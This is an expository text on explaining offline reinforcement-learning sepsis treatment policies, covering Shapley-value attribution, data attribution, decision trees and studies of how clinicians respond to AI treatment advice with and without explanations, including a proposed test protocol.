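The hospital example has one input with two possible values, so a doctor can check the whole policy in a minute. The AI Clinician described each patient with 48 variables. As problems grow, explanations take more computation and may take longer to read. Computing time and reading time can be very different for the same explanation. A list of 48 scores is quick to read but may require an enormous calculation. A decision tree that a computer fits in seconds could take a doctor a working day to check.

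### Dividing a decision among its inputs

Feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to an action. Many attribution methods, including SHAP, build on the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates it with a parliament of 100 members, where two parties have 49 seats each, a third has 2, and a vote needs a majority to pass. If the parties join a coalition one at a time, the second to join always turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Each party comes second in a third of the possible orders, so all three score 1/3 despite their different sizes.

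For a policy, the inputs take the place of the parties. Let v(C) be the probability of an action when only the inputs in the set C are known. Input i, out of a set N of n inputs, then receives the score

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

The bracket is the change in probability when input i becomes known. The fraction is the share of input orderings in which exactly the inputs in C come before i. The scores add up to the difference in probability between knowing every input and knowing none.

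Each input is either known or hidden, so n inputs have 2ⁿ combinations. Twenty inputs have 1,048,576 combinations, and 48 have about 281 trillion. At a million combinations per second, a computer would need about nine years to explain one decision with 48 inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) and *BXRL* (2026) both put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 inputs.

Analysts can instead average over randomly chosen orders. Revealing 48 inputs one at a time takes 49 evaluations and gives one estimate for every input. Using 10,000 random orders takes 490,000 evaluations, and the standard error of each score is at most 0.01 if every evaluation is exact. Halving that error takes four times as many orders.

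### Patients who could not exist

A policy network needs a value for every input, so the software has to fill in the hidden inputs. The usual method, independent replacement, copies their values from randomly chosen patients. Suppose the inputs include systolic, diastolic and mean arterial pressure. The mean always lies between the other two, but independent replacement could create a patient with a mean of 50 and both other readings above 80. The score then depends on the policy's recommendation for an impossible patient.

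In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) measured how often this leads to wrong explanations. They generated 10,000 cases with 20 inputs that normally all had similar values. In 1% of the cases, the first five inputs disagreed with the other fifteen. A model learned to detect these unusual cases perfectly, so a correct explanation would give those five inputs the highest scores. Independent replacement mixed values from different cases, which itself created unusual cases. As a result, a quarter of the explanations were wrong when the data had little noise, and two-thirds were wrong at the highest noise level.

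The alternative, conditional replacement, fills in only values that occur together with the known ones. Frye and colleagues found far fewer errors with it, but it has a drawback that a variation on the hospital example can show. Suppose all severe patients are in intensive care and all mild patients are on a general ward. One policy gives the low dose to severe patients, and another gives it to everyone in intensive care. They make the same decision for all 1,000 patients, so 10% of patients get the low dose under either policy. For a severe patient, the scores are:

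| Method | Policy that uses severity | Policy that uses the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Independent replacement | Severity 0.90, ward 0 | Severity 0, ward 0.90 |
| Conditional replacement | Severity 0.45, ward 0.45 | Severity 0.45, ward 0.45 |

Independent replacement distinguishes the two policies, but only by running them on mild patients in intensive care and severe patients on a general ward, who do not appear in the data. These toy policies follow simple rules, but a neural network could recommend anything for such patients. Conditional replacement avoids these patients but gives the ward half the credit even if the policy ignores it. This matters if the policy is used at a different hospital, where some severe patients are treated on general wards. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) likewise found that independent replacement is sensitive to a model's behaviour outside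 realistic data, and that conditional scores can mislead because correlated inputs receive similar scores.

Developers can also exploit independent replacement to hide what a model uses. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict income, then adjusted it to conceal its dependence on sex. The two versions made the same prediction on 98.5% of the data, but sex scored zero in the adjusted version under independent replacement. Conditional scores were similar for both versions.

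These experiments used ordinary prediction models. An offline policy's network has to extrapolate to invented patients, just as it does to unrecorded actions. Conservative methods offer little protection because they lower the values of poorly supported actions only in recorded states.

### Faster approximations for reinforcement learning

Beechey and colleagues distinguish three things that scores can explain: the policy's choice of action, its estimate of the return, and the return it would actually achieve. The third is closest to what a doctor wants to know, but it is the hardest to calculate offline because it requires the return the policy would get if it had to act without the hidden inputs. For example, if severity were hidden from the policy that gives the low dose to severe patients and no drug to mild ones, it would follow its average behaviour and give no drug 90% of the time.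 All the severe patients in the data received a drug, so nobody can estimate from the records how many would survive without one.

Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the computation by training two neural networks. One uses conditional replacement to predict what the policy would do when any set of inputs is hidden. The other outputs the scores of all inputs at once, so explaining the policy's decision for another patient takes a single calculation.

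In a test on a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 inputs and 53 states, the mean squared error fell below 0.01. A value just under that limit would still mean a typical error of about 0.1, or ten percentage points for a probability. Each network's errors also affected the next network in the chain.

On a version with 36 inputs and at least 280 billion states, the two networks needed about 1.9 million training updates, almost the same as for 24 inputs. This is encouraging, but nobody could calculate the exact scores at that size, so the second network's low training error shows only that it reproduced the first network's approximations. Beechey and Şimşek did not record computing time. On the small version, they found that replacing the first network with randomly sampled states halved the number of updates and improved accuracy.

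They also trained the first network on old data from earlier stages of the policy's learning, which is closer to the offline setting. Reweighting this data towards the final policy reduced the error, but not to the level achieved with fresh data from that policy. Hospital records would be a harder test, because if the policy gives all severe patients the low dose, reweighting leaves the network only five records of severe patients to learn from.

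Another approach uses the same network to choose actions and to explain them, so the explanation does not describe a separate imitation. Farhadyar, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSURE*, trained such a network on tic-tac-toe and on Minesweeper with a 4 × 4 board. They compared its scores for the expected return with exact ones, using a rank correlation that equals 1 if both put the inputs in the same order:

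| Game | Inputs | One network for both tasks | Separate network for explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe, random opponent | 9 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Tic-tac-toe, stronger opponent | 9 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Minesweeper | 16 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

With nine inputs, a correlation of 0.67 means that an input is typically about two places from its correct rank, so a doctor who looked only at the top two or three could easily see the wrong ones. Farhadyar and colleagues report no computing times either.

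Their method also explains uncertainty, separating what comes from hidden inputs from what remains when every input is known, such as uncertainty from an opponent's random moves. It does not cover uncertainty from having too little data, which is the main concern offline. For example, if 80% of patients survive on the low dose, the variance of the outcome is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16, whether the estimate comes from five patients or 5,000.

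### Retraining and gradients

For explanations that point to training records, computing time depends on the number of training runs, because the direct method is to delete records and train again. Leaving out each of 1,000 trajectories in turn takes 1,000 runs, or about six weeks if one run takes an hour. Grouping the trajectories into 10 clusters and leaving out each cluster in turn reduces this to 10 runs, or ten hours. Repeating every run with five random seeds, to see how much the policy changes by chance, multiplies both times by five.

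Clusters give coarser answers. If removing a cluster of 100 trajectories changes a decision, the doctor still does not know which of them mattered. Clusters can also miss the cause. In the hospital example, the recommendation changes only after three of the four low-dose survivors are removed. If each survivor were in a different cluster, removing any one cluster would probably leave the recommendation unchanged, so no cluster would seem to matter.

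Testing every combination of 10 clusters would find such cases but would take 1,024 training runs. In *ShaplEIG*, Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues (2026) propose a method for choosing which combinations to test when each test takes a lot of time or computation. After each test, a statistical model predicts the results of the untested combinations and is used to select the one that should reveal most about the Shapley values.

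The compute needed for retraining matters most for large neural networks. The AI Clinician used a table of 750 states, and its developers built 500 versions of the model, so they could feasibly have deleted a few hundred groups of patients in turn and retrained it each time.

Gradient-based attribution avoids retraining. *A Snapshot of Influence* compares two gradients, each of which has one number for every parameter in the network. One is for the probability of the action to be explained, and the other is for the training objective on a single record. The record's score is

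$$I_i = \sum_{j} \nabla f(\theta_j) \cdot \nabla L(\theta_j, z_i)$$

where θⱼ stands for the network's parameters at training step j, f is the logarithm of the action's probability, and L is the objective that training tries to increase for record zᵢ. The sum covers the steps that used the record. Suppose a network has two parameters and the gradient for the action is (2, 1). A record with the gradient (1, 0.5) scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5, so training on it made the action more likely. A record with the gradient (−1, 1) scores −1 and made the action less likely.

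Because the framework was built for online learning, it scores only the records from one round of training at a time. A second version uses a measure of the policy's return instead of the action's probability. In a simple grid game, many of the most harmful records by this measure gave the program a wrong estimate of whether an action was better than average.

Removing harmful records let the program match ordinary training in 20% to 67% fewer rounds across several simulated tasks, while removing random records made training worse. For a 2.7-billion-parameter language model learning to write less toxic text, removing harmful records cut total running time to about a quarter.

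These results show that the scores can identify records that hurt training, but not that deleting a high-scoring record would change a particular decision. The paper acknowledges that its scores lack a clear counterfactual meaning.

The records stay fixed in offline training, so developers could add up the scores over all of training instead of only a single round. If they saved 20 versions of the network, scoring 1,000 records would take about 20,000 gradient calculations, compared with 100,000 for a single training run that passes through the same records 100 times.

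An ordinary gradient could still miss influential records in Q-learning, because a record also changes the targets for earlier steps and the gradient treats those targets as fixed. For example, it could miss a record from the end of a hospital stay that made an earlier dose look good. The version that explains the return needs fresh data from the current policy, which an offline developer doesn't have. Developers could still check the scores for single actions with the controls from Nautiyal's experiment, deleting random records and ranking records by gradient size alone.

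### How much people have to read

A decision tree with d levels of questions has up to 2ᵈ leaves, so a tree of depth 5 has up to 32 and a tree of depth 10 has up to 1,024. A doctor following one decision would answer ten questions instead of five in the deeper tree, but a reviewer approving the whole policy at half a minute per leaf could need more than eight hours instead of 16 minutes. Each leaf is also based on less data as the tree grows. If the AI Clinician's 17,083 admissions were spread evenly over 1,024 leaves, each leaf would have about 17.

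A short tree can still be impossible to understand. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) extracted trees from networks that play Atari games. To keep the trees manageable, they first used a neural network to compress each group of screen images into 16 numerical features. One path through a tree checks whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08, then chooses action 7. These steps are easy to follow, but nobody can judge whether they make sense without knowing what the features mean. Qian and colleagues identify this as a problem for future work. In their LunarLander tests, the inputs were physical quantities such as speed and angle, so people could relate the rules to the task.

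Developers can reduce the reading by grouping inputs or patients, by sampling decisions, or by explaining only the decisions that doctors dispute.

Grouping variables also reduces computation. If doctors sort 48 variables into eight groups, such as kidney function and circulation, exact Shapley values need only 256 combinations of groups. But effects within a group can cancel out. If low blood pressure raises the probability of a vasopressor by 30 percentage points and another circulation measurement lowers it by 30, the group's score may be close to zero, making circulation seem irrelevant. Grouping patients can also hide differences within a group, such as when a policy treats most members normally and a few dangerously.

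Random sampling shows typical behaviour but easily misses rare cases. In the hazard tests of the AI Clinician, only 661 of 984,269 decision points involved patients with very low blood pressure and signs of low blood volume. A random sample of 1,000 decision points would miss all of them about half the time. Reviewers can sample separately from each group they already worry about, but this doesn't address dangers that nobody has thought of.

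Explaining only disputed decisions directs attention to the surprising advice. In the hospital example, the policy disagrees with the doctors about the 95 severe patients who received the high dose, so the reviewer reads 95 cases instead of 1,000. However, the reviewer doesn't see the five patients who received the low dose, because the policy agrees with their doctors, even though those five are the only evidence for the disputed advice.

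It also leaves out mistakes the policy shares with doctors, such as giving almost no treatment for very low blood pressure. And it may only slightly reduce the amount of explanation needed. In almost a third of the AI Clinician's states, doctors chose the recommended treatment at most 5% of the time, so nearly every decision in those states would count as disputed.

A reviewer with time for 200 cases could divide that time among the disputed decisions with the largest estimated effect on survival, the records that support them, and a random sample of decisions on which the policy and the doctors agree. Only the random sample can reveal a problem the reviewer was not looking for.

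### The largest problems tested

The following table gives one of the larger published tests for each kind of explanation:

| Kind of explanation | Size of the test | What researchers could check |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 16 inputs, in Minesweeper | Used as the correct answer |
| Approximate Shapley values | 36 inputs, at least 280 billion states | Whether training settled; accuracy only on smaller versions |
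| Influence of single records on a value estimate | 6,863 transitions from real patients | One doctor's judgement of six transitions |
| Deleting clusters and retraining | 717 Seaquest trajectories | Changes in actions and estimated values |
| Gradient scores | Language model with 2.7 billion parameters | Whether removing records improved training |
| Trees learned from records | 11,482 sepsis patients | Off-policy estimates of value |
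| Trees extracted from a network | Atari games with up to 18 actions | Agreement with the network and score in the game |
| Policy graphs | 32,768 states in a production task | Predictions against simulated runs |
| Counterfactual trajectories | 1,000 simulated sepsis patients | Estimates against the original simulator |

The sizes are not comparable, because a problem with few inputs can have many records and a huge network can perform a simple task. A large test in one environment is also weak evidence of how an explanation will perform in another. On RoadRunner, an Atari game with 18 actions, the trees Qian and colleagues extracted from two networks earned 98.9% and 102.7% of the networks' returns. On LunarLander, which is much simpler to describe, one tree chose the same action as its network in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of the network's return.

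Developers can test an approximate Shapley method on a smaller version of their own problem. They could train a sepsis policy on the 12 variables that doctors consider most important, calculate exact scores from all 4,096 combinations of them, and compare the approximate scores with these. If the scores disagree, developers should not rely on the approximation for 48 variables. If they agree, the approximation may still fail on the full problem, but developers will have measured its error on real patient data.

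## Testing explanations with practitioners

Even an accurate explanation that doctors have time to read may not improve their decisions. To find out, researchers have to give practitioners advice and watch what they do with it. Most studies have used past or simulated patients, because testing deliberately wrong advice on current patients would be dangerous.

### Choosing what to measure

Studies of treatment advice use four main outcomes, and each can look good for the wrong reason:

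| Outcome | Usual measure | What a good result can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust | Ratings of usefulness or confidence | Doctors may like an explanation that makes their decisions worse |
| Agreement | Share of decisions that match the advice, or change in dose | The advice may be wrong, or doctors may have planned the same treatment anyway |
| Detection of unsafe advice | Share of dangerous recommendations that doctors stop | Doctors may stop good advice too |
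| Quality of the final decision | Expert ratings | The experts may be wrong |

Suppose researchers know the best treatment for each of 100 test cases. Doctors choose it in 70 cases without help, and a policy recommends it in 60. If an explanation convinces doctors to always follow the policy, their agreement with it rises to 100% and their trust in it probably rises too, but the number of cases in which they choose the best treatment falls from 70 to 60.

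Now suppose an explanation helps doctors recognise good advice. They follow the policy's advice in 55 of the 60 cases where it is right, and still choose the best treatment in 28 of the other 40. They make 83 good decisions, although they agree with the policy in at most 67 cases. Agreement is therefore informative only if researchers report it separately for good and bad advice. With an offline policy, nobody knows in advance which advice is good, so researchers have to prepare test cases where they can judge the advice by some independent standard.

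### Higher ratings and unchanged decisions

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, asked 24 intensive care clinicians from one American hospital system to think aloud while making treatment decisions for four past patients on a screen. Fifteen of the clinicians were senior physicians. The advice came from a version of the AI Clinician that the team had retrained on newer records. The team chose moments when the model's recommendation differed from the treatment doctors had most often given to similar patients.

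Each clinician treated one patient without advice and one with a written recommendation. For the third patient, a chart beside the recommendation showed the five measurements that best explained how the model had classified the patient. For the fourth, a chart compared five possible treatments by estimated value and by how often doctors had used them.

On a seven-point scale, clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful with the chart of measurements than with text alone, and they reported that the chart increased their confidence more. Their decisions hardly changed. They chose the recommended combination of fluids and vasopressors about 42% of the time with each of the three versions of the advice, compared with 33% when they saw no advice. With 24 decisions per version, that is a difference of two decisions. The versions always came in the same order, so growing familiarity with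 the system may have affected the ratings. In two of the four cases, most senior physicians who saw no advice made the same choice as the policy, so agreement with the policy does not show that the advice influenced anyone.

The chart of measurements showed why the model had placed a patient in one of its 750 groups, but not why a treatment suited that group. One clinician wondered why a low level of urea in the blood should lead to fluids instead of vasopressors, which the chart did not explain. Another saw the estimated values, asked, "This higher score means that they had better outcomes?" and then accepted the advice, although the score was the model's estimate and not a recorded outcome. In a study that treated agreement as success, this misunderstanding would have counted in favour of the explanation.

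The recordings also showed that "followed" and "not followed" are poor categories. Seven clinicians ignored the advice throughout, three accepted or rejected it as a whole, and two always accepted some part of it. The other twelve negotiated, for example by accepting the fluids and postponing the vasopressor. In 14 of their 36 decisions with advice, they agreed with the policy on only one of the two treatments.

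Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, tested the effect of an explanation on a larger group. They asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe hourly doses for past patients, using the original AI Clinician's advice. After four practice cases, each doctor treated 12 patients under a mixture of four conditions. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the team could compare their doses with those of doctors who saw only the patient's data:

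| Additional information | Difference in fluid dose (mL per hour) | Difference in vasopressor dose (µg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Doses that other doctors gave similar patients | 70 | 0.04 |
| The policy's recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| The recommendation with an explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The differences were statistically significant when doctors saw the policy's advice but not when they saw other doctors' doses. Adding an explanation made no substantial difference. These figures ignore direction, so they include some chance variation. Even two groups of doctors who both saw no advice would prescribe slightly different average doses. The experiment had no standard for a good dose, so nobody can tell whether the changes would have helped patients.

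The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was most typical of the assigned group, so it had the same gap as the chart in the think-aloud study. Some doctors said the listed measurements made little physiological sense. The result is therefore evidence against this simple explanation, and other kinds might do better. Doctors rated the explanation's usefulness at about 2 out of 5, and those who rated it higher did not follow the advice more closely.

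In cancer treatment, doctors did follow advice more closely when they trusted it more. Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, asked doctors to adjust radiation doses midway through treatment for lung or liver cancer, first alone and then with advice. The advice came from a policy trained in a model of radiotherapy fitted to patient data (*A clinical decision support system for AI-assisted decision-making in response-adaptive radiotherapy (ARCliDS)*). After seeing the advice, doctors changed 41 of 72 decisions for lung cancer and 34 of 72 for liver cancer. The correlation between their trust in a recommendation and the closeness of their final dose to it was 0.59 for lung cancer and 0.70 for liver cancer.

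This result conflicts less with the prescribing experiment than it seems to. The radiotherapy doctors rated their trust in each recommendation on the same page where they entered the final dose, so both answers probably reflected a single judgement. The doctors in the prescribing experiment rated explanations in general, and only once, at the end. Niraula and colleagues had no group that reconsidered its decisions without advice, so some of the changes may have happened because doctors thought about the case a second time. The doctors' decisions became more alike after they saw the advice, but that is an improvement only if the new doses were better.

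### Detecting unsafe advice

Two papers describe the same experiment, in which physicians received safe and unsafe advice in a simulated intensive care ward at Imperial College London: *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) and *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). They give the same ethics approval number, report the same six-patient design, and refer to each other as companion papers. The 2025 paper covers all 38 physicians and the 2024 paper covers the 19 whose eye movements the equipment could record, so their results count as one piece of evidence.

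Each physician examined a mannequin, read the patient's chart and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor. A screen then showed a recommendation with four explanations, and the physician could change the doses. The researchers had invented all six recommendations. Four were safe, and two had dangerously high or low doses, such as a large increase in vasopressors for a patient with high blood pressure and infected, leaking heart valves. Finally, the physicians said whether they would stop a machine that was about to carry out the recommendation.

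The physicians stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations (about 63 of 76) and 29% of safe ones (about 44 of 152). The 2025 paper's summary gives 92% for unsafe recommendations, but that figure also includes physicians who asked for a senior opinion. The 29% for safe recommendations excludes these requests, even though physicians made them in 36% of safe cases, so it is fairer to compare 83% with 29%.

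Physicians can also reject a recommendation and still be influenced by it. Vasopressor doses changed by an average of 0.08 µg per kg per minute after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice. The physicians most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for help, which would offer some protection on a real ward. After each physician decided whether to stop or allow unsafe advice, an experimenter playing a nurse tried to change their mind. Two junior physicians who had stopped the advice gave in.

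The explanations included the policy's estimated advantage over other doses, the predicted change in mortality, the five most important measurements, and the three most influential training examples. Physicians made an average of 962 fixations on the whole screen when advice was unsafe, compared with 704 when it was safe. They made an average of 94 fixations on the explanations when advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small group. Nagendran and colleagues concluded that explanations did not appear to protect physicians from bad advice.

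The experiment could not properly test that, because each patient's explanations were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so they gave physicians little help in telling a reasonable dose from a dangerous one. The experiment also had no group without explanations. The 83% therefore shows that doctors can often recognise extreme doses, but not whether explanations helped or hindered them.

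Physicians rated the training examples, which resemble the data attribution described earlier, 1.4 out of 4 for usefulness, well below the 3.2 they gave explanations in general. However, they looked at the training examples most, relative to the space each explanation took up. This may only mean that the examples contained more text, but it is another reason not to rely on ratings alone.

### Measuring the quality of the final decision

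In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) gave 220 clinicians descriptions of patients with depression and compared their treatment choices with an expert consensus. Some descriptions came with a recommended antidepressant and one of several kinds of explanation. Clinicians did not choose significantly better treatments with recommendations than without them. According to Nagendran and colleagues, explanations also did not protect clinicians from deliberately poor recommendations.

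In the largest study of advice on treating sepsis, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) analysed the decisions of 228 critical care physicians in the United States. Most worked in academic hospitals and had more than five years' experience in intensive care. Each physician treated four to six difficult cases based on real patients, and received no advice on one of them, chosen at random.

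The system produced its advice by comparing the patient with past patients, not by using a reinforcement learning policy. A neural network found the 100 most similar situations in past patients' records, and the system grouped them by which of 12 treatment plans followed. Each plan combined one of four choices about fluids with one of three about vasopressors. The system recommended the plan whose group had the lowest rate of death in hospital.

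This method has the same weaknesses as the hospital example. If doctors had used all 12 plans equally often, each plan would have data from about eight patients, and rarer plans have fewer. Confounding is also likely. On one screen in the paper, the recommended treatment is to stop fluids and gradually withdraw all vasopressors, because similar patients who received this treatment had the lowest mortality. But doctors often withdraw vasopressors because a patient is already recovering, which could explain the lower mortality.

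In off-policy evaluation on 6,928 other patients, the system's estimated value was nevertheless 2.97 higher than the doctors', with a reward of +15 for survival and −15 for death. Ignoring discounting and smaller rewards along the way, that is about ten more survivors per 100 patients, which seems implausibly high. For the 40% of patients with widely differing treatment options, the system's estimated value was 1.43 lower, although the confidence interval included zero. The physicians in the experiment received cases of this difficult kind.

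To define a good decision, five intensive care specialists with 15 to 22 years' experience rated every available treatment in every case from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help). They did not see the system's advice. When their ratings for a treatment differed by more than three points, they discussed it and agreed on a score. Otherwise the researchers used the median. The researchers called the highest-scoring treatment or treatments in each case "optimal". Each case had one to four optimal treatments, and in at least one case the highest score was only 5.

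"Optimal" therefore means that experts preferred the treatment, not that patients survived more often after it. If the system had recommended a better treatment than the experts' choice, physicians who followed it would have scored lower. The experiment can show whether doctors correct advice that experts consider poor, but not whether they recognise advice that is better than the experts' own.

The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three forms of advice:

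| Form of advice | Optimal decisions | Expected if physicians always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw the system's recommendations did much better than the recommendations themselves (56.3% versus 31.8%). Physicians without advice already did 15.3 percentage points better than the system, which accounts for most of the gap. The recommendation is associated with the other 9.2 points, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.077). The advantage over no advice was significant in a supplementary analysis that adjusted for the quality of the advice and accepted "good enough" treatments.

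The advantage of one recommendation over options to avoid was clearer (p = 0.002). The team had planned to analyse the full seven-point ratings but switched to the share of optimal decisions because it is easier to interpret. In the planned analysis, the same comparison was only just significant (p = 0.049). The results favour one recommendation over options to avoid, but they do not establish that one recommendation is better than no advice.

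### How physicians improved on poor advice

Sivaraman and colleagues compared each decision with the recommended plan to see how physicians had used the advice. They called a plan adjacent if it matched the recommendation on either fluids or vasopressors and was one step away on the other. When the recommendation was poor, physicians who saw it chose an adjacent plan 38.8% of the time, compared with 25.5% for physicians without advice. When it was good, they chose an adjacent plan 21.3% of the time, compared with 48.7% for physicians without advice.

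When the advice was poor, plans adjacent to the recommended one were far more likely to be optimal than distant ones. Some physicians therefore seem to have moved towards the recommendation and stopped at a better treatment. In the case of a 63-year-old woman with a kidney infection, the share of physicians who planned to give fluid first, and a vasopressor only if she did not respond, rose by 24 percentage points. The system could not have recommended this plan because its options did not include conditional treatments.

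This finding depends on how close the policy's recommendations were to good treatments. If a mistaken recommendation is close to a good treatment, a doctor who follows it halfway may still choose well. But moving towards a policy that withholds treatment from a patient with very low blood pressure could do harm. The figure of 31.8% implies that the recommended treatment was optimal in only about two of the six cases, so the comparison between good and poor advice involves very few patients. The team also added this analysis after collecting the data, so it is better suited to suggesting an explanation than confirming one.

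Physicians did not reliably recognise poor advice. They chose exactly the recommended plan 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% without advice, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the recommendation was poor. When the system warned against a high-quality treatment, physicians chose the treatments it warned against only 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% without advice.

In written comments, seven physicians, five of whom had seen a single recommendation, said the advice had made them think harder about the case. Several who saw two or three options were frustrated when the options contradicted each other. The quality of decisions differed significantly between the three groups, but usability ratings did not. The experiment did not compare the same recommendation with and without an explanation, but 23 of the 158 physicians who commented asked for a causal explanation of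 the advice.

### Where the results agree and conflict

| Study | Participants | Source of advice | Wrong advice identified? | Comparison with and without explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antidepressants, 2021 | 220 clinicians | Machine learning system | Yes, deliberately poor | Several kinds of explanation |
| Think-aloud, 2023 | 24 clinicians | Retrained AI Clinician | No | Yes, in a fixed order |
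| Prescribing, 2023 | 86 doctors | AI Clinician | No | Yes |
| Simulated ward, 2024 and 2025 | 38 physicians | Invented | Yes, extreme doses | No |
| Radiotherapy, 2025 | 17 evaluations | Policy trained in a fitted model | No | No |
| Difficult sepsis cases, 2026 | 228 physicians | Outcomes of similar patients | Yes, by expert rating | No |

Advice changed at least some decisions in all the sepsis and radiotherapy studies. Ratings predicted behaviour poorly in most of them, except in radiotherapy, where participants were asked about trust and dose together. The "negotiation" in the think-aloud study resembles the adjacent choices in the 2026 experiment, but those two studies share several researchers. Another team ran both the prescribing experiment and the simulated ward, so the evidence on sepsis comes largely from two groups.

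The results on bad advice seem to conflict. Physicians on the simulated ward stopped most unsafe advice, while those in the 2026 experiment adopted poor recommendations about as readily as good ones. The most likely reason is that the researchers at Imperial College chose extreme doses that most doctors would recognise as wrong, whereas the 2026 system made mistakes that looked more reasonable. An offline policy can make both kinds of error, so a test needs to include both.

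None of the four sepsis studies both identified errors in the policy's advice and compared advice with and without explanations. They therefore do not show whether an explanation helps a doctor reject a policy's mistakes.

### A test protocol

The following protocol would test this for an offline sepsis policy and one kind of explanation:

1. Select 16 past patients whom the policy has not seen, including some for whom its advice is surprising. Ask five specialists to rate 12 possible treatments for each patient without seeing the advice. Replace any patient for whom they cannot agree on which treatments are good and which are dangerous.
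2. Train a second policy with a deliberate fault, for example by hiding a measurement that the doctors in the test will be able to see. From the two policies, collect one good and one bad recommendation for each patient. Include both extreme and plausible errors, and make sure that some errors are far from any good treatment.
3. Generate the explanation for each recommendation from the policy that made it. The explanation then describes the real reasons for the bad advice, and a doctor has a chance to notice that an important measurement is missing.
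4. Randomly assign doctors to receive no advice, advice alone, or advice with an explanation. If enough doctors take part, give a fourth group explanations taken from other patients, to test whether the mere presence of an explanation persuades people.
5. Show each doctor 12 of the patients, eight with good advice and four with bad advice, without revealing these numbers. Start with good advice, as on the simulated ward. Doctors in every group decide once, then look again and make a final decision. The group without advice only gets the second look.
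6. Compare the quality of final decisions separately for good and bad advice. Count dangerous decisions as well, and record how far doses moved. Ask about trust only at the end.
7. Tell the doctors afterwards which advice was wrong, so that they don't take it back to their own patients.

The separate results matter because an explanation can help with good advice and harm with bad advice. Suppose that the team tests two explanations, A and B, with these invented results:

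| Group | Good decisions when advice is good | Good decisions when advice is bad |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 50% | 50% |
| Advice alone | 70% | 40% |
| Advice with explanation A | 80% | 25% |
| Advice with explanation B | 68% | 48% |

Because two-thirds of the advice in the test is good, the overall averages for A and B are almost equal, at 61.7% and 61.3%. But A makes doctors follow the policy more often whether it is right or wrong, while B helps them to reject errors. If the policy gives good advice in a share p of real cases, the expected share of good decisions is

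$$p \, G_{\text{good}} + (1-p) \, G_{\text{bad}}$$

where the two values of G come from the table. Explanation A improves on advice alone only if p is above 60%, and B only if p is below 80%. Nobody knows p for an untested offline policy, so B is the safer choice until a trial provides an estimate. The formula treats all errors as equally serious, which is why the protocol also counts dangerous decisions.

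The team also needs enough doctors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two shares g₁ and g₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{7.84\,\big[g_1(1-g_1) + g_2(1-g_2)\big]}{(g_1-g_2)^2}$$

independent decisions. Detecting the harm from A with bad advice, a fall from 40% to 25%, takes about 149 decisions per group. Detecting the benefit of B, a rise from 40% to 48%, takes about 600. One doctor's decisions tend to resemble each other, so both numbers have to be larger. With four bad recommendations per doctor and a correlation of 0.1 between a doctor's decisions, they increase by 30%. The team would then need 49 doctors per group to detect the harm from A and 195 to detect the benefit of B. A test of B with three groups would require 585 doctors, more than twice as many as in the 2026 experiment. A smaller test could still rule out an explanation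 that does as much harm as A.

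## Explaining a policy to non-experts

The test protocol for doctors relies on specialists who can tell a good dose from a dangerous one. Patients and their relatives usually can't, so they need an explanation for a different purpose. In the hospital example, suppose the daughter of a severely ill patient learns that a computer program recommends the low dose, although doctors nearly always give patients like her mother the high one. She can't check the program, but she may have to speak for her mother.

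### What a relative can judge

If someone explains the facts in ordinary language, the daughter can judge whether the policy's goal is acceptable. That goal includes only survival, while her mother may care just as much about avoiding permanent kidney damage. The daughter can also compare the alternatives once she knows what they are and how earlier patients did on each. And she can understand how certain the recommendation is if she learns that only five severely ill patients received the low dose.

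The patient's daughter cannot validate the policy technically. Her comfort with the advice is not evidence that the data support it or that the five patients were comparable to her mother. Asking her to approve the policy would make her responsible for something she can't check. Doctors should ask her about facts that may be missing from the records, such as a bad reaction to the drug years ago.

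People can judge whether a character's behavior meets a goal without knowing anything about machine learning. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), 21 people decided whether a computer-controlled character in an apple-farming game behaved "respectfully" among other characters' orchards. More than half were unfamiliar with reinforcement learning, but this didn't matter because they were asked what they themselves considered respectful.

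### Recognising the goal

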